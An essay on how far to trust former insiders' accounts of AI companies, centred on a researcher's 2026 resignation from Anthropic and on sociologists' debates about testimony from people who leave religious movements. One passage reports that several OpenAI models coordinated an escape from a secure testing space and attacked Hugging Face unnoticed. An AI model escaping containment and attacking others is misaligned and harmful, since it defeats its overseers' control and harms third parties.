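# How far to trust former insiders' accounts of AI companies

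## What former insiders say about AI companies, and who has to judge it

A former insider is someone who worked at an AI company or helped govern it, has since resigned or lost the job, and describes what happened inside. Such accounts are now common in public argument about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk, and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least five notable exits or mass statements over safety since 2023. Outsiders learn things from these people that they could hardly learn otherwise, but they have to allow for the possibility that someone who quit may want the decision to look justified.

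The most widely read account so far came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability; a self-improving system would help to build its own successors.) As Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

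*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Leike's had drawn about 6 million views. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days, though House Republican leaders showed little hurry. None of this is evidence of whether Coxon is right. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. The process can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

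Neither company commented at first. Anthropic then gave CBS a statement about the strength of its safeguards, and on 13 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo, who collected both remarks in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), points out that Amodei shared Coxon's diagnosis but not his remedy. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei had written in an essay published the day before his CNN remark that pacing AI development does not mean halting it.

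Some of Anthropic's current staff were blunter than their employer. Evan Hubinger leads its work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a second researcher, Samuel Marks, who wrote in a personal capacity that concern rises with seniority. A third, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". These replies confirm that people inside the company are afraid, and Hubinger's confirms that it lacks such a plan. They do not obviously confirm the charge of irresponsibility. A company that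 is trying its best may still be acting irresponsibly, but showing that takes a further argument.

Critics first questioned how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He said four months, in an interview that Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. In a reply that Osterhout (2026) reprints in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised at so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". paddo cites a report that Coxon joined in July, which would make it about two months. By any of these figures, he knew OpenAI far better than he knew Anthropic. Other sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared. paddo attributes this to an ordinary press embargo, which seems right. It shows that Coxon planned his exit, as someone telling the truth might also do. He left two months before his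 Anthropic shares would have begun to vest, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation, though he still holds equity in OpenAI.

### Why evaluators depend on these accounts

Here, an evaluator is anyone who must judge a former insider's account: a regulator, court, legislator, auditor, journalist or author of a safety rating. Evaluators can try out a model once a company has released it, but they mostly cannot see the tests done before release, the models the company keeps to itself, or the meetings where managers decided that a worrying result did not justify a delay.

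Two episodes from the same summer illustrate the gap. On the day Coxon resigned, Nolan reports, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The training had started on 28 August, so the public found out eleven days late, and only because OpenAI chose to mention it. The second episode is more worrying. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) recounts that several OpenAI models coordinated an escape from a secure testing space and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI research, without their developers noticing. Hugging Face at least had a chance of detecting the attack because it was the target, but outsiders have no chance of detecting a failure that stays inside a company.

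An evaluator investigating such a failure can ask the company, its current staff, or its former staff, and all of them have interests. The company has a product to sell and, in the case of Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, a stock offering to prepare. Current staff have jobs to keep and often own shares. So an evaluator who dismisses former insiders for having an interest is left with witnesses who also have interests.

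Legislators have begun to seek out former insiders. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of the city council, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify on 5 October. Coxon confirmed that he would, alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to come after Menin's office warned them of subpoenas. One of the bills before the council would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that follow from violations they report. That would give former insiders a new motive to allege violations, but a fairly safe one, because they would be paid only if the city recovered a penalty, and someone would presumably have checked the allegation by then.

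### Five kinds of claim

The claims in Coxon's posts and interviews need to be judged separately, because they are of different kinds, and a bias that would make one unreliable may barely affect another. A former insider can report an event they witnessed or a document they saw, judge a culture, attribute a motive to other people, or make a forecast.

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and added, "I hear the same people express fear privately." Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces the post. His first statement is about motive, while his second reports events, the private conversations he heard. Selection and memory bias such reports, since someone who has decided that his industry is dangerous will probably remember fearful remarks better than indifferent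 ones. Still, a conversation has a date and other participants whom an evaluator can ask, and in this case Hubinger and Marks spoke up without being asked.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic, his former employer, compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This evidence favours Anthropic on the kind of event a regulator would care about most. Coxon worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." An evaluator has good reason to believe his admission because it does not help his case, but a few months in pretraining would not have shown him everything.

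Coxon's case offers no clear example of a document, and Gizmodo notes that he acknowledged revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. A hypothetical former employee might describe an email in which a manager ordered testers to cut a safety test from two weeks to one. Bias could affect which email the witness mentions, and could lead the witness to forget a reply that reversed the order, but it cannot change what the email says. An evaluator with the power to obtain the whole exchange hardly needs to trust the witness, while one without that power, such as a journalist, still has to decide how far to believe them.

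Judgements of a company's culture are harder to check than accounts of events. Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas staff at Anthropic understand them well. No log or email could settle whether he is right. His judgement depends on whom he sat near and how much alarm he thinks the situation deserves. A person who expects catastrophe within a few years will find most colleagues complacent, so bias can shape the account without any false statement of fact. Time spent at a company also matters more for judging its culture than for reporting an event, so Coxon's view of OpenAI deserves more weight than his view of Anthropic, where he spent less time. An evaluator would want to hear from many other people, including some who do not share his fears. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US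 government to support tools for pacing development. The letter is only a rough indication of opinion inside the industry, because it counts only the people who signed.

Former insiders have to guess their colleagues' motives from what those colleagues said and did. The wish to justify themselves can distort this part of their accounts the most, since leaving looks better if the people who stayed were greedy or cowardly. Coxon, though, was rather kind to those who stayed, guessing that Anthropic is "locked in a race to get there first" because its people believe that nobody else would act responsibly. Marks, who still works at Anthropic, gave nearly the same explanation, citing commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Their agreement is some evidence for this explanation, because their interests differ. But the evidence is weaker than it might be, since it flatters current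 staff to believe they race only because their competitors are worse.

The remaining claims are forecasts, such as "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything". Coxon's most quoted sentence is harder to classify. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Strictly, this reports a belief, and the report has held up well, but some readers mistook it for a prediction of extinction by 2030. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) separates the steps in such a prediction, each of which needs its own argument. Developers might build dangerous capabilities by 2030, but someone would then have to deploy them, the safeguards would have to fail, and everyone would have to die as a result, which is a much more extreme outcome than a major cyberattack.

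Insider status helps with the early part of that chain and not much with the rest. Someone who has used unreleased models and knows the training plans can probably say more than an outsider about what AI will do next year, but has no special insight into how governments, security teams or rival companies will respond. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger answered a different question, so the comparison is loose. But his figure is not far from theirs, and his access to Anthropic's models seems unlikely to have made a large difference to it.

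Agreement among colleagues also helps less here. Corroboration is support for a claim from a source that does not depend on the person making it. Hubinger can corroborate Coxon on what Hubinger believes, since he knows his own mind best. But on whether AI will kill everyone, the two of them drew on much the same evidence and probably many of the same conversations. The security researcher Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, makes this point rudely. He describes people in a bubble who reinforce one another's fears while their employers enjoy the publicity, because AI that could end humanity sounds worth investing in. He wants anyone who predicts extinction to say exactly how it would happen, which is a fair demand to make of a forecast. It does not undermine the report about what insiders believe, since people in a bubble can still sincerely hold their beliefs.

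Solender quotes an anonymous senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The Democrat has a point, since a wild forecast is some evidence of poor judgement. But an evaluator who applied this rule strictly would reject what a witness saw last spring because of what the witness expects in 2030, even though insiders have the most to offer on what they saw and the least on forecasts.

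### Three questions about a witness

Disputes over credibility also tend to mix up three questions: whether the person could know what they claim, whether they mean it, and whether self-interest has shaped what they noticed or now remember. Bremmer's jibe about six weeks is about knowledge. The suspicion that the affair was a marketing ploy is about sincerity. Coxon gave up unvested shares, which is decent evidence against that suspicion because few people would do so for a stunt.

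The shares do not settle the question about interest, and if anything they make it more pressing. Anyone who has given up a lot for a decision has a reason to go on seeing it as the right one, and may come to remember the old workplace as a little worse than it was. Sociologists call this reconstruction, which means retelling one's past to fit one's present beliefs and self-image, with or without intent to deceive. Nothing on the public record shows that Coxon has done this, and his remark that he saw no compromise of safety at Anthropic suggests that he has resisted it to some degree.

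These sociologists study new religious movements, their neutral term for groups often called cults or sects, and have argued about such witnesses for decades. Some of their terms also apply to AI companies. A leaver has left an organisation, and a stayer is still in it. An apostate is a leaver who goes on to oppose the group in public; the word describes a role and is not an insult. A researcher who quits Anthropic and quietly takes another job is a leaver. Coxon is both a leaver and an apostate. Bryan Wilson, the best-known sceptic among these scholars, held that people who leave religious movements are unreliable witnesses because they need to justify themselves. If he was right, the worry may extend to people who leave AI companies, and perhaps with more force to those who were dismissed, such as the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026.

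An evaluator who accepts that a former insider has a motive for self-justification could respond in three ways. The evaluator could exclude the account, discount it, or treat it as a lead and check it against emails, logs and what other people in the room say. Discounting requires deciding how much less to believe the account than the same words from someone with no stake. In Coxon's case, a council member who excluded his account would lose his admission about Anthropic along with his warning, and one who resolved to check everything he said would have no way to check his forecast. Which of these responses does the motive justify, and for which kinds of claim?

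## The case for distrust: Bryan Wilson on people who leave

Bryan Wilson, an Oxford sociologist who studied minority religions for more than forty years, came close to choosing exclusion, and for every kind of claim at once. He put the view most bluntly in *Apostates and New Religious Movements*, a four-page essay that he dated 3 December 1994. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. An apostate has two things to explain: why he joined the movement, and why he then turned against it. Both changes are usually sudden.
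2. To explain them he reconstructs his past, excusing himself and blaming his former associates.
3. He learns to tell the result as an "atrocity story", which has a standard plot. He was lonely or depressed when the movement found him, it won him over with false promises, it took his money or his unpaid labour, and in the end he came to his senses.
4. Newspapers like such stories and use each new one as an occasion to repeat the old ones, so he has a reason to enlarge his grievances.
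5. Therefore neither a researcher nor a court "can readily regard the apostate as a creditable or reliable source of evidence".

Wilson had published the second and third steps four years earlier, and the essay quotes the passage. It comes from *Sectarian Studies*, the opening chapter of a book on sects, in which Wilson (1990) advised sociologists on choosing informants. He preferred people with "no personal motives for what they tell", and wrote that the evidence of apostates "has to be used with circumspection". He hedged his description of the apostate, who was "generally" in need of self-justification and "not uncommonly" rehearsed an atrocity story. By 1994 he wrote that the apostate "must always be seen" as someone whose history predisposes him to bias.

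Kent and Swanson (2017), in *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members*, take the later text to mean that scholars and courts should avoid apostates entirely. Wilson did not go quite that far. He kept the word "readily", and a source that nobody can readily call reliable may still be worth consulting, though he did not say when.

The bigger change is that Wilson extended the advice to courts, and advice that works for sociologists may serve courts badly. A sociologist wants to know what life in a movement is usually like, and can find another informant if the first has a grievance. A court has to decide whether a particular thing happened, and the person with the grievance may be the only witness willing to talk.

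Even sociologists have sometimes had to rely on outside sources. Barker (2011), a British sociologist of religion who studied the Unification Church (the "Moonies"), recalls defending a colleague's use of such sources by arguing that the movement was not open to research. She then needed about two years to get in on her own terms, which included independent funding and a full list of British members from which to draw a random sample. An evaluator outside an AI company is in the position Barker was in before she gained access, so Wilson's preference for disinterested informants is little help.

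### Where the suspicion came from

By 1971 some North American parents, alarmed that their grown children had joined groups such as the Hare Krishnas or the Children of God, were turning to Ted Patrick, who claimed he could "deprogram" converts. He and his imitators took converts from the group, often by force, and argued with them until they gave up the new faith. Kent and Swanson put the number of deprogrammings in the high hundreds at least, and probably in the thousands. The sociologist David Bromley counted 397 coercive cases among members of the Unification Church alone between 1973 and 1986. When Patrick succeeded, he tried to get the convert to sign a denunciation of the group and, if possible, repeat it at a press conference.

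In March 1975, when Linda Epstein was 19, her parents tricked her into going to a Toronto hotel room where Patrick and his associates were waiting. After three nights she signed a prepared statement that the Hare Krishnas had controlled her mind so completely that she would have killed her parents on their orders. In it she also asked the authorities to remove her if she ever went back, "regardless of what I may say or do at the time". She went back in late December, swore that she had done so voluntarily, and said that she had signed the statement under duress.

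At least one of Epstein's two accounts was wrong, and it is more likely to be the first, given the conditions in which she signed it. That prepared statement also included the claim that if she went back, she could not be speaking freely, which was an attempt to discredit her second account before she gave it. So the deprogrammers had a cruder rule than Wilson's for ignoring a class of witness.

Most sociologists were highly critical of deprogramming, according to *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming*. They had reason to worry that it would spread. Shupe, Spielmann and Stigall, in *Deprogramming* (1978), described growing sympathy for it among courts and legislators. Some legislators proposed "conservatorship" bills, which would essentially have let parents legally remove adult children from controversial groups by force, as Langone explains in *The Two "Camps" of Cultic Studies*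 (2000). Former members' denunciations were useful evidence for such bills, so a scholar who doubted the denunciations was also defending religious liberty.

This history justifies distrust of statements that people sign in captivity, but it does not obviously justify distrust of people who leave. Duress makes any statement unreliable, including praise for a movement from a member it has locked in a room. Wilson's essay does not mention deprogramming, and he did not distinguish apostates who were removed by force from those who left voluntarily.

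Wilson did mention Maria Monk, whose *Awful Disclosures of the Hotel Dieu Nunnery* (1836) told lurid stories of convent life and delighted anti-Catholic campaigners. He called such stories largely fictional. More importantly, Kent and Swanson add that the book was fabricated to pass as a former member's account. It is therefore a poor example of what people who leave do, though it does show that someone may invent a witness to satisfy an eager audience. The remedy is to check whether the witness was ever inside, which takes very little work when the person claims to have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic.

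### How a choice of topic became a verdict

The phrase "atrocity story" predates Wilson's use of it. Kent and Swanson trace a close relative, "atrocity tales", to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used it in 1963 for stories that stigmatised people tell about their mistreatment by everyone else. In 1979 Bromley, Anson Shupe and J. D. Ventimiglia reversed this usage in a study of how former members of the Unification Church and their supporters used stories of abuse to discredit the church and justify measures such as deprogramming. Whether a story held a kernel of truth, they wrote, "is not only difficult to validate in many cases but is also irrelevant".

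Setting truth aside was defensible for their purpose. Someone who studies how wartime rumours spread need not find out which were true, because true and false ones may spread in the same way. But such a study cannot show whether the stories are true, and some later writers drew on this literature as though it had. In 1981 Bromley and Shupe still wrote that such stories "may be true, false, or embellished". The same year Shupe wrote that movements bent on repression recruit apostates to supply evidence, "however embellished and exaggerated", and invent apostates if they can't find any. By 1989 another scholar, James Lewis, was calling the stories "untrustworthy descriptions of their respective religious groups".

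Langone, who ran an organisation of cult critics, accepts that "atrocity tale" may never have been meant as a judgement on whether an account was true, but says that both camps came to take it as one. The word "tale" probably encouraged that reading. He points out that nobody called current members' favourable accounts "benevolence tales".

Scholars who did ask whether the stories were true got mixed answers. Later in 1979 Bromley and Shupe, who treated truth as irrelevant, grouped Monk's book, a forgery, with *Wife No. 19* (1875). In that book Ann-Eliza Young attacked Mormon polygamy and her former husband, the church's leader Brigham Young. She had a very strong motive to discredit him, yet modern historians still cite her. One of them agrees with her that the handcart migration of 1856, in which at least 220 Mormons died on the way to Utah, was Brigham Young's worst blunder.

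The sociologists who judged former members' accounts in that period had their own interests too. In a 1995 address that Langone quotes, Barker admitted that social scientists had sometimes withheld unflattering information about movements because they expected others to use it to justify practices like deprogramming.

### Kliever's version

Seven weeks after Wilson dated his essay, Lonnie Kliever, a professor of religious studies in Dallas, finished a longer statement of the same case. In *The Reliability of Apostate Testimony About New Religious Movements*, Kliever states that the Church of Scientology had asked for his expert opinion. He is more careful than Wilson about who leaves and how. He says that only a small minority of departures come about by force. Citing studies of former members, he says that most people leave voluntarily and speak well of some of what they experienced. He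 directs his criticism at a smaller group who leave bitter and go to the press or the courts.

Kliever compares apostates to people after a bad divorce. The longer and deeper their commitment was, the more urgently they need to blame the other side, until small flaws become "huge evils" and disappointments become betrayals. Anti-cult organisations and fundamentalist churches then give them a ready-made vocabulary of brainwashing and rescue, so each apostate's story comes out much like the last. Wilson wrote mainly about the press. Kliever adds that apostates have to find a new place in the world, and that the people who welcome them have their own view of what happened to them.

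The comparison with divorce is a good one, but it also shows that a biased witness can be right about the facts. A former spouse may be unfair about whose fault it was and still be right that there was a second bank account. Long commitment may make people bitter, but it also gives them time to learn things. Ian Bremmer complained that Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic too briefly to judge it, while Kliever's argument implies that a ten-year veteran would be a worse witness. An evaluator who accepted both objections would find few former insiders credible.

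Kliever's conclusion also gets stronger as he goes. He begins by saying that courts, scholars and journalists should not accept apostates uncritically, which few people would dispute. Later he says that apostates "can hardly be regarded as reliable informants", and that even leavers with no grudge call for caution. In his last sentence he says that apostates fail to meet the standards of objectivity and professional competence "required of expert witnesses". That may well be true, and it was worth saying because some apostates had testified as experts. But an ordinary witness reports what he saw instead of giving expert opinions, and he needs no professional competence to say that someone took his passport.

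### The witness who means every word

The best case for distrust is that people who leave can reshape their stories to suit their current group without lying. It builds on Wilson's 1990 book, where he wrote that converts gradually drop the "idiosyncratic elements" from their account of why they converted and repeat the reasons that their group prefers. Nobody instructs them to do this. They learn which parts of the story are well received. Kent and Swanson note that Wilson did not himself extend the point to apostates, but the extension is easy. Marybeth Ayella, a critic of the dismissive view, accepted something like it in 1993 when she wrote that both groups' accounts are "strongly shaped by individuals' current reference groups".

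Suppose a tester leaves an AI company some time after her manager postponed a safety test. When she first tells the story, she says that the manager gave a reason, that she found it weak, and that she let the matter go. Her listeners already distrust the company, and they are interested in the postponement but bored by the reason. After a year of interviews, she no longer mentions the reason or her own silence, and she says the manager "buried" the test, though she has believed everything she said.

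If accounts drift like this, several of the usual grounds for trusting a witness are weaker. Coxon gave up unvested shares, which is evidence that he is sincere, but the tester is sincere too, and her account still drifted. Consistency doesn't help much either, because rehearsing a story makes it more consistent. Several leavers who agree may have settled on a shared version by talking to one another. A message that the tester sent to a colleague in the week of the postponement would be better evidence than any of these, because she wrote it before she had an audience.

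All this is a serious reason for care, but not a reason to prefer the accounts of people who stayed. Wilson observed the process in converts, who were still members, and an employee who explains every week why the company's safety work is adequate also has an approving audience.

### From having a motive to being unreliable

Wilson's conclusion does not follow from his premises, even if they are all true. An apostate who wants to justify himself might tell his story even if it were false. But somebody whom a movement really had deceived would have the same motive and would tell much the same story, that he was lonely, that the movement made him promises and exploited him, and that he got out. An evaluator therefore cannot use this pattern to distinguish an honest victim from an embellisher. The similarity between atrocity stories does not help either, because it could come from a shared script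 or from a movement that recruited everybody in the same way.

To conclude that apostates are unreliable, Wilson needed to show that the motive often leads them to make false statements, and that researchers and judges cannot catch enough of these by checking. He supported the first claim by appealing to "various instances" but did not describe any, and the only supposed apostate he named was Maria Monk. He gave no argument for the second. The first claim may still be true, and surveys of former members are relevant to it, but describing people's motives cannot establish how often they make false statements.

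Wilson's warning is strongest for claims like "they tricked me into joining", which justify the apostate's own conduct and cannot be checked. An evaluator should give an apostate's unsupported word little weight on such claims.

The clearest example of moving from questioning a witness's motives to excluding her evidence comes from a lawsuit that two former members, Vicki and Richard Aznaran, brought against Scientology. The *Declaration of Professor Lonnie D. Kliever* (1991) argued that Scientology is a religion and that the Aznarans had practised it as one. In the same case, the *Motion to Exclude Testimony of Margaret Singer* (1991) attacked a witness whose theory of coercive persuasion underlay the Aznarans' claim. One heading reads "Singer's sample is biased", and another says that Singer's own bias "disqualifies her from testifying as an expert". The objection to her sample is a good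 kind, because a court can check how she chose her subjects and whether the choice distorted her results. The objection to Singer herself would exclude her evidence without anyone having to find a mistake in it.

### Who published Wilson

Freedom Publishing, a Scientology imprint in Los Angeles, issued Wilson's 1994 essay. Former members have often made accusations against Scientology, so it had an obvious interest in his conclusion. Dismissing the essay for that reason would treat Wilson as he treated apostates, with less excuse. He was assessing testimony, which people have to take on trust, whereas readers can check an argument for themselves. Even if they don't know who published the essay, they can see that a former member's motive for making an accusation does not show the accusation is false.

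But readers have to take some of the essay on trust, such as the unnamed instances and the report of what academics "have come to recognize". The publisher matters somewhat here, because the essay did not go through peer review, where a referee might have asked for the instances. Wilson also had an interest in the question, since he had appeared as an expert witness on sects in four countries, and courts that cannot rely on apostates have more need of academic experts. To support treating the atrocity story as a genre, he cited a chapter by Shupe and Bromley in a 1981 book he had edited. The book came from Rose of Sharon Press, which Christianity Today's *Moonies Seek Niche in American Religion* identifies as the Unification Church's publishing house.

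None of this shows that Wilson tailored his views to suit a sponsor. He had already made the central claims about apostates' motives in 1990, in a book from Oxford's Clarendon Press. Sponsorship is better evidence that movements select scholars who already agree with them, and so have no need to corrupt anyone. *Academic Compromise in the Social Scientific Study of Alternative Religions* (Kent and Krebs, 1998) describes two movements that put favourable academic studies into their publicity packs. We can therefore infer little from Wilson's and Kliever's essays about what scholars in general thought, just as we can infer little about most former members from the angriest apostate in a newspaper.

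Wilson's critics also publish through organisations on their own side. Kent and Swanson's history appeared in the journal of the International Cultic Studies Association, the successor to Langone's organisation, and Kent had himself come under attack for using former members' accounts. If we rejected Wilson's essay because of its publisher, we would have to reject their reply too.

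## The case for hearing them: a subjective account can still be accurate

The simplest reply to Wilson comes from Jean Duhaime of the Université de Montréal, who studied three books by people who had left new religious movements. He concluded that subjectivity alone is not enough to dismiss such stories. Duhaime spoke on former members' testimony at a congress in Amsterdam in August 1997, and his chapter on the testimonies of converts and former members appeared in *New Religions in a Postmodern World* (2003), a selection of the congress papers. The programme published by CESNUR (1997), the Turin research centre behind the congress, lists a session called "The Great European Cult Scare" and a talk on how to reduce religious liberty "to an Empty Shell", so he was not addressing a meeting of cult critics.

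Duhaime concludes only that a story can be subjective without being unreliable. An evaluator can still dismiss a story because letters contradict it or because its author was never a member. Three books could not show how often former members get things right, but his point is logical and did not need a larger sample.

Subjective, biased and false accounts are different things, though they are easy to confuse. The tester mentioned earlier, who left an AI company after her manager postponed a safety test, could give any of the three. If she says she felt sick when she heard about the delay, her account is subjective but may be true. If she leaves out the manager's reason, her account is biased because the omission makes him look worse, though every sentence in it may still be true. If she says he cancelled the test, when he ran it a month later, her account is false, but a colleague with no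 grudge could make the same mistake by misremembering a date.

Bias matters because an account can mislead by leaving things out, even when every sentence in it is true. An evaluator can address the tester's omission by asking the manager, but one who refuses to hear the tester won't know there is anything to ask about.

### What scholars missed by not asking

Kent and Swanson quote two sociologists who objected in 1985 to the way their colleagues treated former members. One of them, James Beckford, wrote that it would be indefensible to rely on former members alone for information about how a movement works, and "equally indefensible" to deny that their accounts can tell us anything interesting. He said they were interesting about "the social position of ex-members", which is a smaller claim than saying they are a good source on the movement. Even so, some people called him an anticultist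 because he was willing to listen to former members and worried parents.

Robert Balch complained that David Bromley and Anson Shupe, who had called the truth of atrocity stories irrelevant, paid little attention when a horror story turned out to be true. They usually answered that such incidents were rare in new religions or common in the rest of society. Balch wondered whether Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein would ever have broken the Watergate story if they had approached the government that way.

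Either would be a good answer to whether new religions are more dangerous than other institutions, but neither helps establish whether the abuse happened. The Watergate comparison is also more apt than it looks, because one of the reporters' main sources, Hugh Sloan, was a former insider. He had resigned as treasurer of President Nixon's re-election committee and had every reason to distance himself from what its money had paid for. But Woodward and Bernstein did not print whatever he told them, so the example supports listening to people like Sloan more than it supports believing them.

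Balch later saw a research team leave such people out. In 1993 James Lewis and Gordon Melton coordinated a study of the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American group led by Elizabeth Clare Prophet. Balch and his student Stephan Langdon, who examined the study, reported that nobody on the team showed any interest in interviewing defectors, even though some had belonged to Prophet's inner circle. Near the end, Lewis's wife happened to talk to a disaffected former member, who arranged a meeting with about 30 others. By then most of the team had gone home. Nobody investigated the allegations raised at the meeting, and the published results left them out. We cannot tell from this whether the allegations were true, but anyone who relied on the published study would not have known about them.

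Corroboration seems to have made little difference to some scholars. In 2001 Kent wrote about Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force, which former members had described as a programme of forced labour and re-education. He used eight former members' accounts, along with Scientology's own policies, court documents and a current member's internet posts. Lorne Dawson, a sociologist and Scientology consultant, objected that Kent relied heavily on a few people with a grudge. Dawson admitted that he did not have Kent's materials, but wrote that in some respects "it is not relevant whether or not the facts are true".

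That is a startling thing for a scholar to write. But the report of it comes from Kent, who sat on the editorial board of the journal that published his and Swanson's history. Dawson may have meant only that a weak method stays weak even when it happens to produce a true result, which is reasonable. It would still be a poor objection to Kent's study, because checking former members' accounts against documents strengthens the method.

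### What visitors do not see

Amy Siskind belonged to the Sullivan Institute, a Marxist psychotherapy community, and earned a doctorate in sociology after she left. In 2001 she granted that former members may be too negative "to some extent", but she argued for using their accounts anyway because controversial groups stage what outsiders see. The Family, formerly the Children of God, kept "show homes" for visitors. A researcher who toured one could have recorded everything objectively and accurately and still have described only what the group had staged.

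Lewis Carter, who wrote a book about Rajneeshpuram, the Oregon commune of the guru Rajneesh, thought moderate former members could be especially useful because they may combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's detachment. Bromley accepted this in 1998, although Kent and Swanson complain that he did not revise his earlier work.

Carter's preference for moderates is sensible when a researcher has plenty of former members to choose from. But the people a group treated worst will often be the angriest, so a researcher who interviews only calm former members may conclude that nothing very bad happened.

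Former members also have inside knowledge only of the parts of a group they worked in. Someone who cooked for the leader knows who came to dinner but probably not what was in the financial accounts. Current members have inside knowledge too, but former members are usually freer to share it, since current members of some groups may fear punishment for even mild criticism. An evaluator who could interview current members in private, with real protection, would need former members less.

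### Ann-Eliza Young's memoir

It is hard to know how far to trust an insider's account when nobody else can describe the same events. Ann-Eliza Young's *Wife No. 19* is useful here because historians have since studied much of what it describes. Bromley and Shupe cited it in "The Tnevnoc Cult" ("convent" spelled backwards), where they argued that bigotry, rather than any serious threat, drove the repression of religious movements in the nineteenth century.

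Much of what she wrote about public events was right. She described the handcart migration of 1856, in which poor converts dragged their belongings to Utah, limited to 17 pounds of baggage and a pound of flour a day. The best confirmation that it was a disaster comes from Leonard Arrington and Davis Bitton, who had no wish to help her. They wrote a history of the Mormons with the permission of the church's highest leaders, who raised no objection to the finished text. They noted that historians had called the Mormon migration the best organised in American history. In a footnote that didn't cite Young, they also reported an estimate that between 197 and 217 people died in two of the handcart companies.

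James Lewis also used this as one of his two sources on Mormonism in 1989, when he called captivity tales untrustworthy. Neither source discussed Young's arguments, so they were no basis for judging her book.

Young also wrote about killings that modern historians confirm happened. In the Mountain Meadows massacre of 1857, Mormon militiamen and their Indian auxiliaries killed about 120 disarmed men, women and children who were travelling through Utah. That same autumn, militiamen captured a trader named Richard Yates, who was then killed, and attackers killed five of the six Californians in the Aiken party.

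She is less reliable on who was behind it. Young blamed the Danites, a secret Mormon band whose purpose, she wrote, was "putting obnoxious persons out of the way". The band did exist, apparently with about 300 members, but historians say it operated in Missouri for around five months in 1838, six years before she was born. Young believed it had revived in Utah in the 1850s, but the historians Kent and Swanson cite do not establish this. She had some grounds for her belief, since John D. Lee, a prominent figure at Mountain Meadows, had been a Danite, and some Mormons at the time also suspected the band. She was probably repeating a rumour that believers shared rather than embellishing a grievance, and people who stay in a group are just as likely to repeat such rumours.

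Her account of her own marriage is the hardest part to check. The historian David Brion Davis summarised it in 1960, neither endorsing nor rejecting it. She said that Brigham Young's almost superhuman powers enchanted her and paralysed her will, and that she finally gave in because the church was threatening to ruin her parents. The enchantment is the kind of claim that Wilson taught us to doubt, since it excuses her and nobody else could have observed it. The threat to her parents also excuses her, but letters or financial records could in principle support it.

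Kent and Swanson are right that Bromley and Shupe should not have grouped Young's memoir with Maria Monk's forgery, but its accuracy about massacres and migrations is only modest evidence about the private matters on which a historian would have to rely on her word. Young was about thirteen at the time of the Mountain Meadows massacre and was not there, so her accuracy about it shows mainly that she had good sources or that the story was well known. Historians could confirm what she wrote about public events because other people had left records of them, and they could have learned about those events from the same records without her.

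Bromley and Shupe may also have been right that bigotry drove much of the hostility to Mormons. But bigots can repeat true accusations, and they probably prefer true ones when they have them.

### Before the disasters

Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, made a much bolder claim for hostile witnesses in *Dear Colleagues*, a paper based on a talk he gave in 1997. He began with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese movement that released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed 13 commuters. According to press reports, four Americans, two of them scholars of new religions, flew to Tokyo that May to defend the movement and said that Aum could not have produced the gas. It later emerged that Aum had also committed a triple murder in 1989 and a gas attack in 1994 that killed seven people.

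Beit-Hallahmi thought this was part of a pattern. In recent catastrophes, he wrote, the allegations of "hostile outsiders and detractors" had been closer to reality "in every single case" than any other accounts. He added that since the mass deaths at Jonestown in 1978, former members' statements had proved more accurate than those of researchers and apologists. He named nine groups, including the People's Temple (the group at Jonestown), the Branch Davidians, the Solar Temple, Heaven's Gate and Aum itself.

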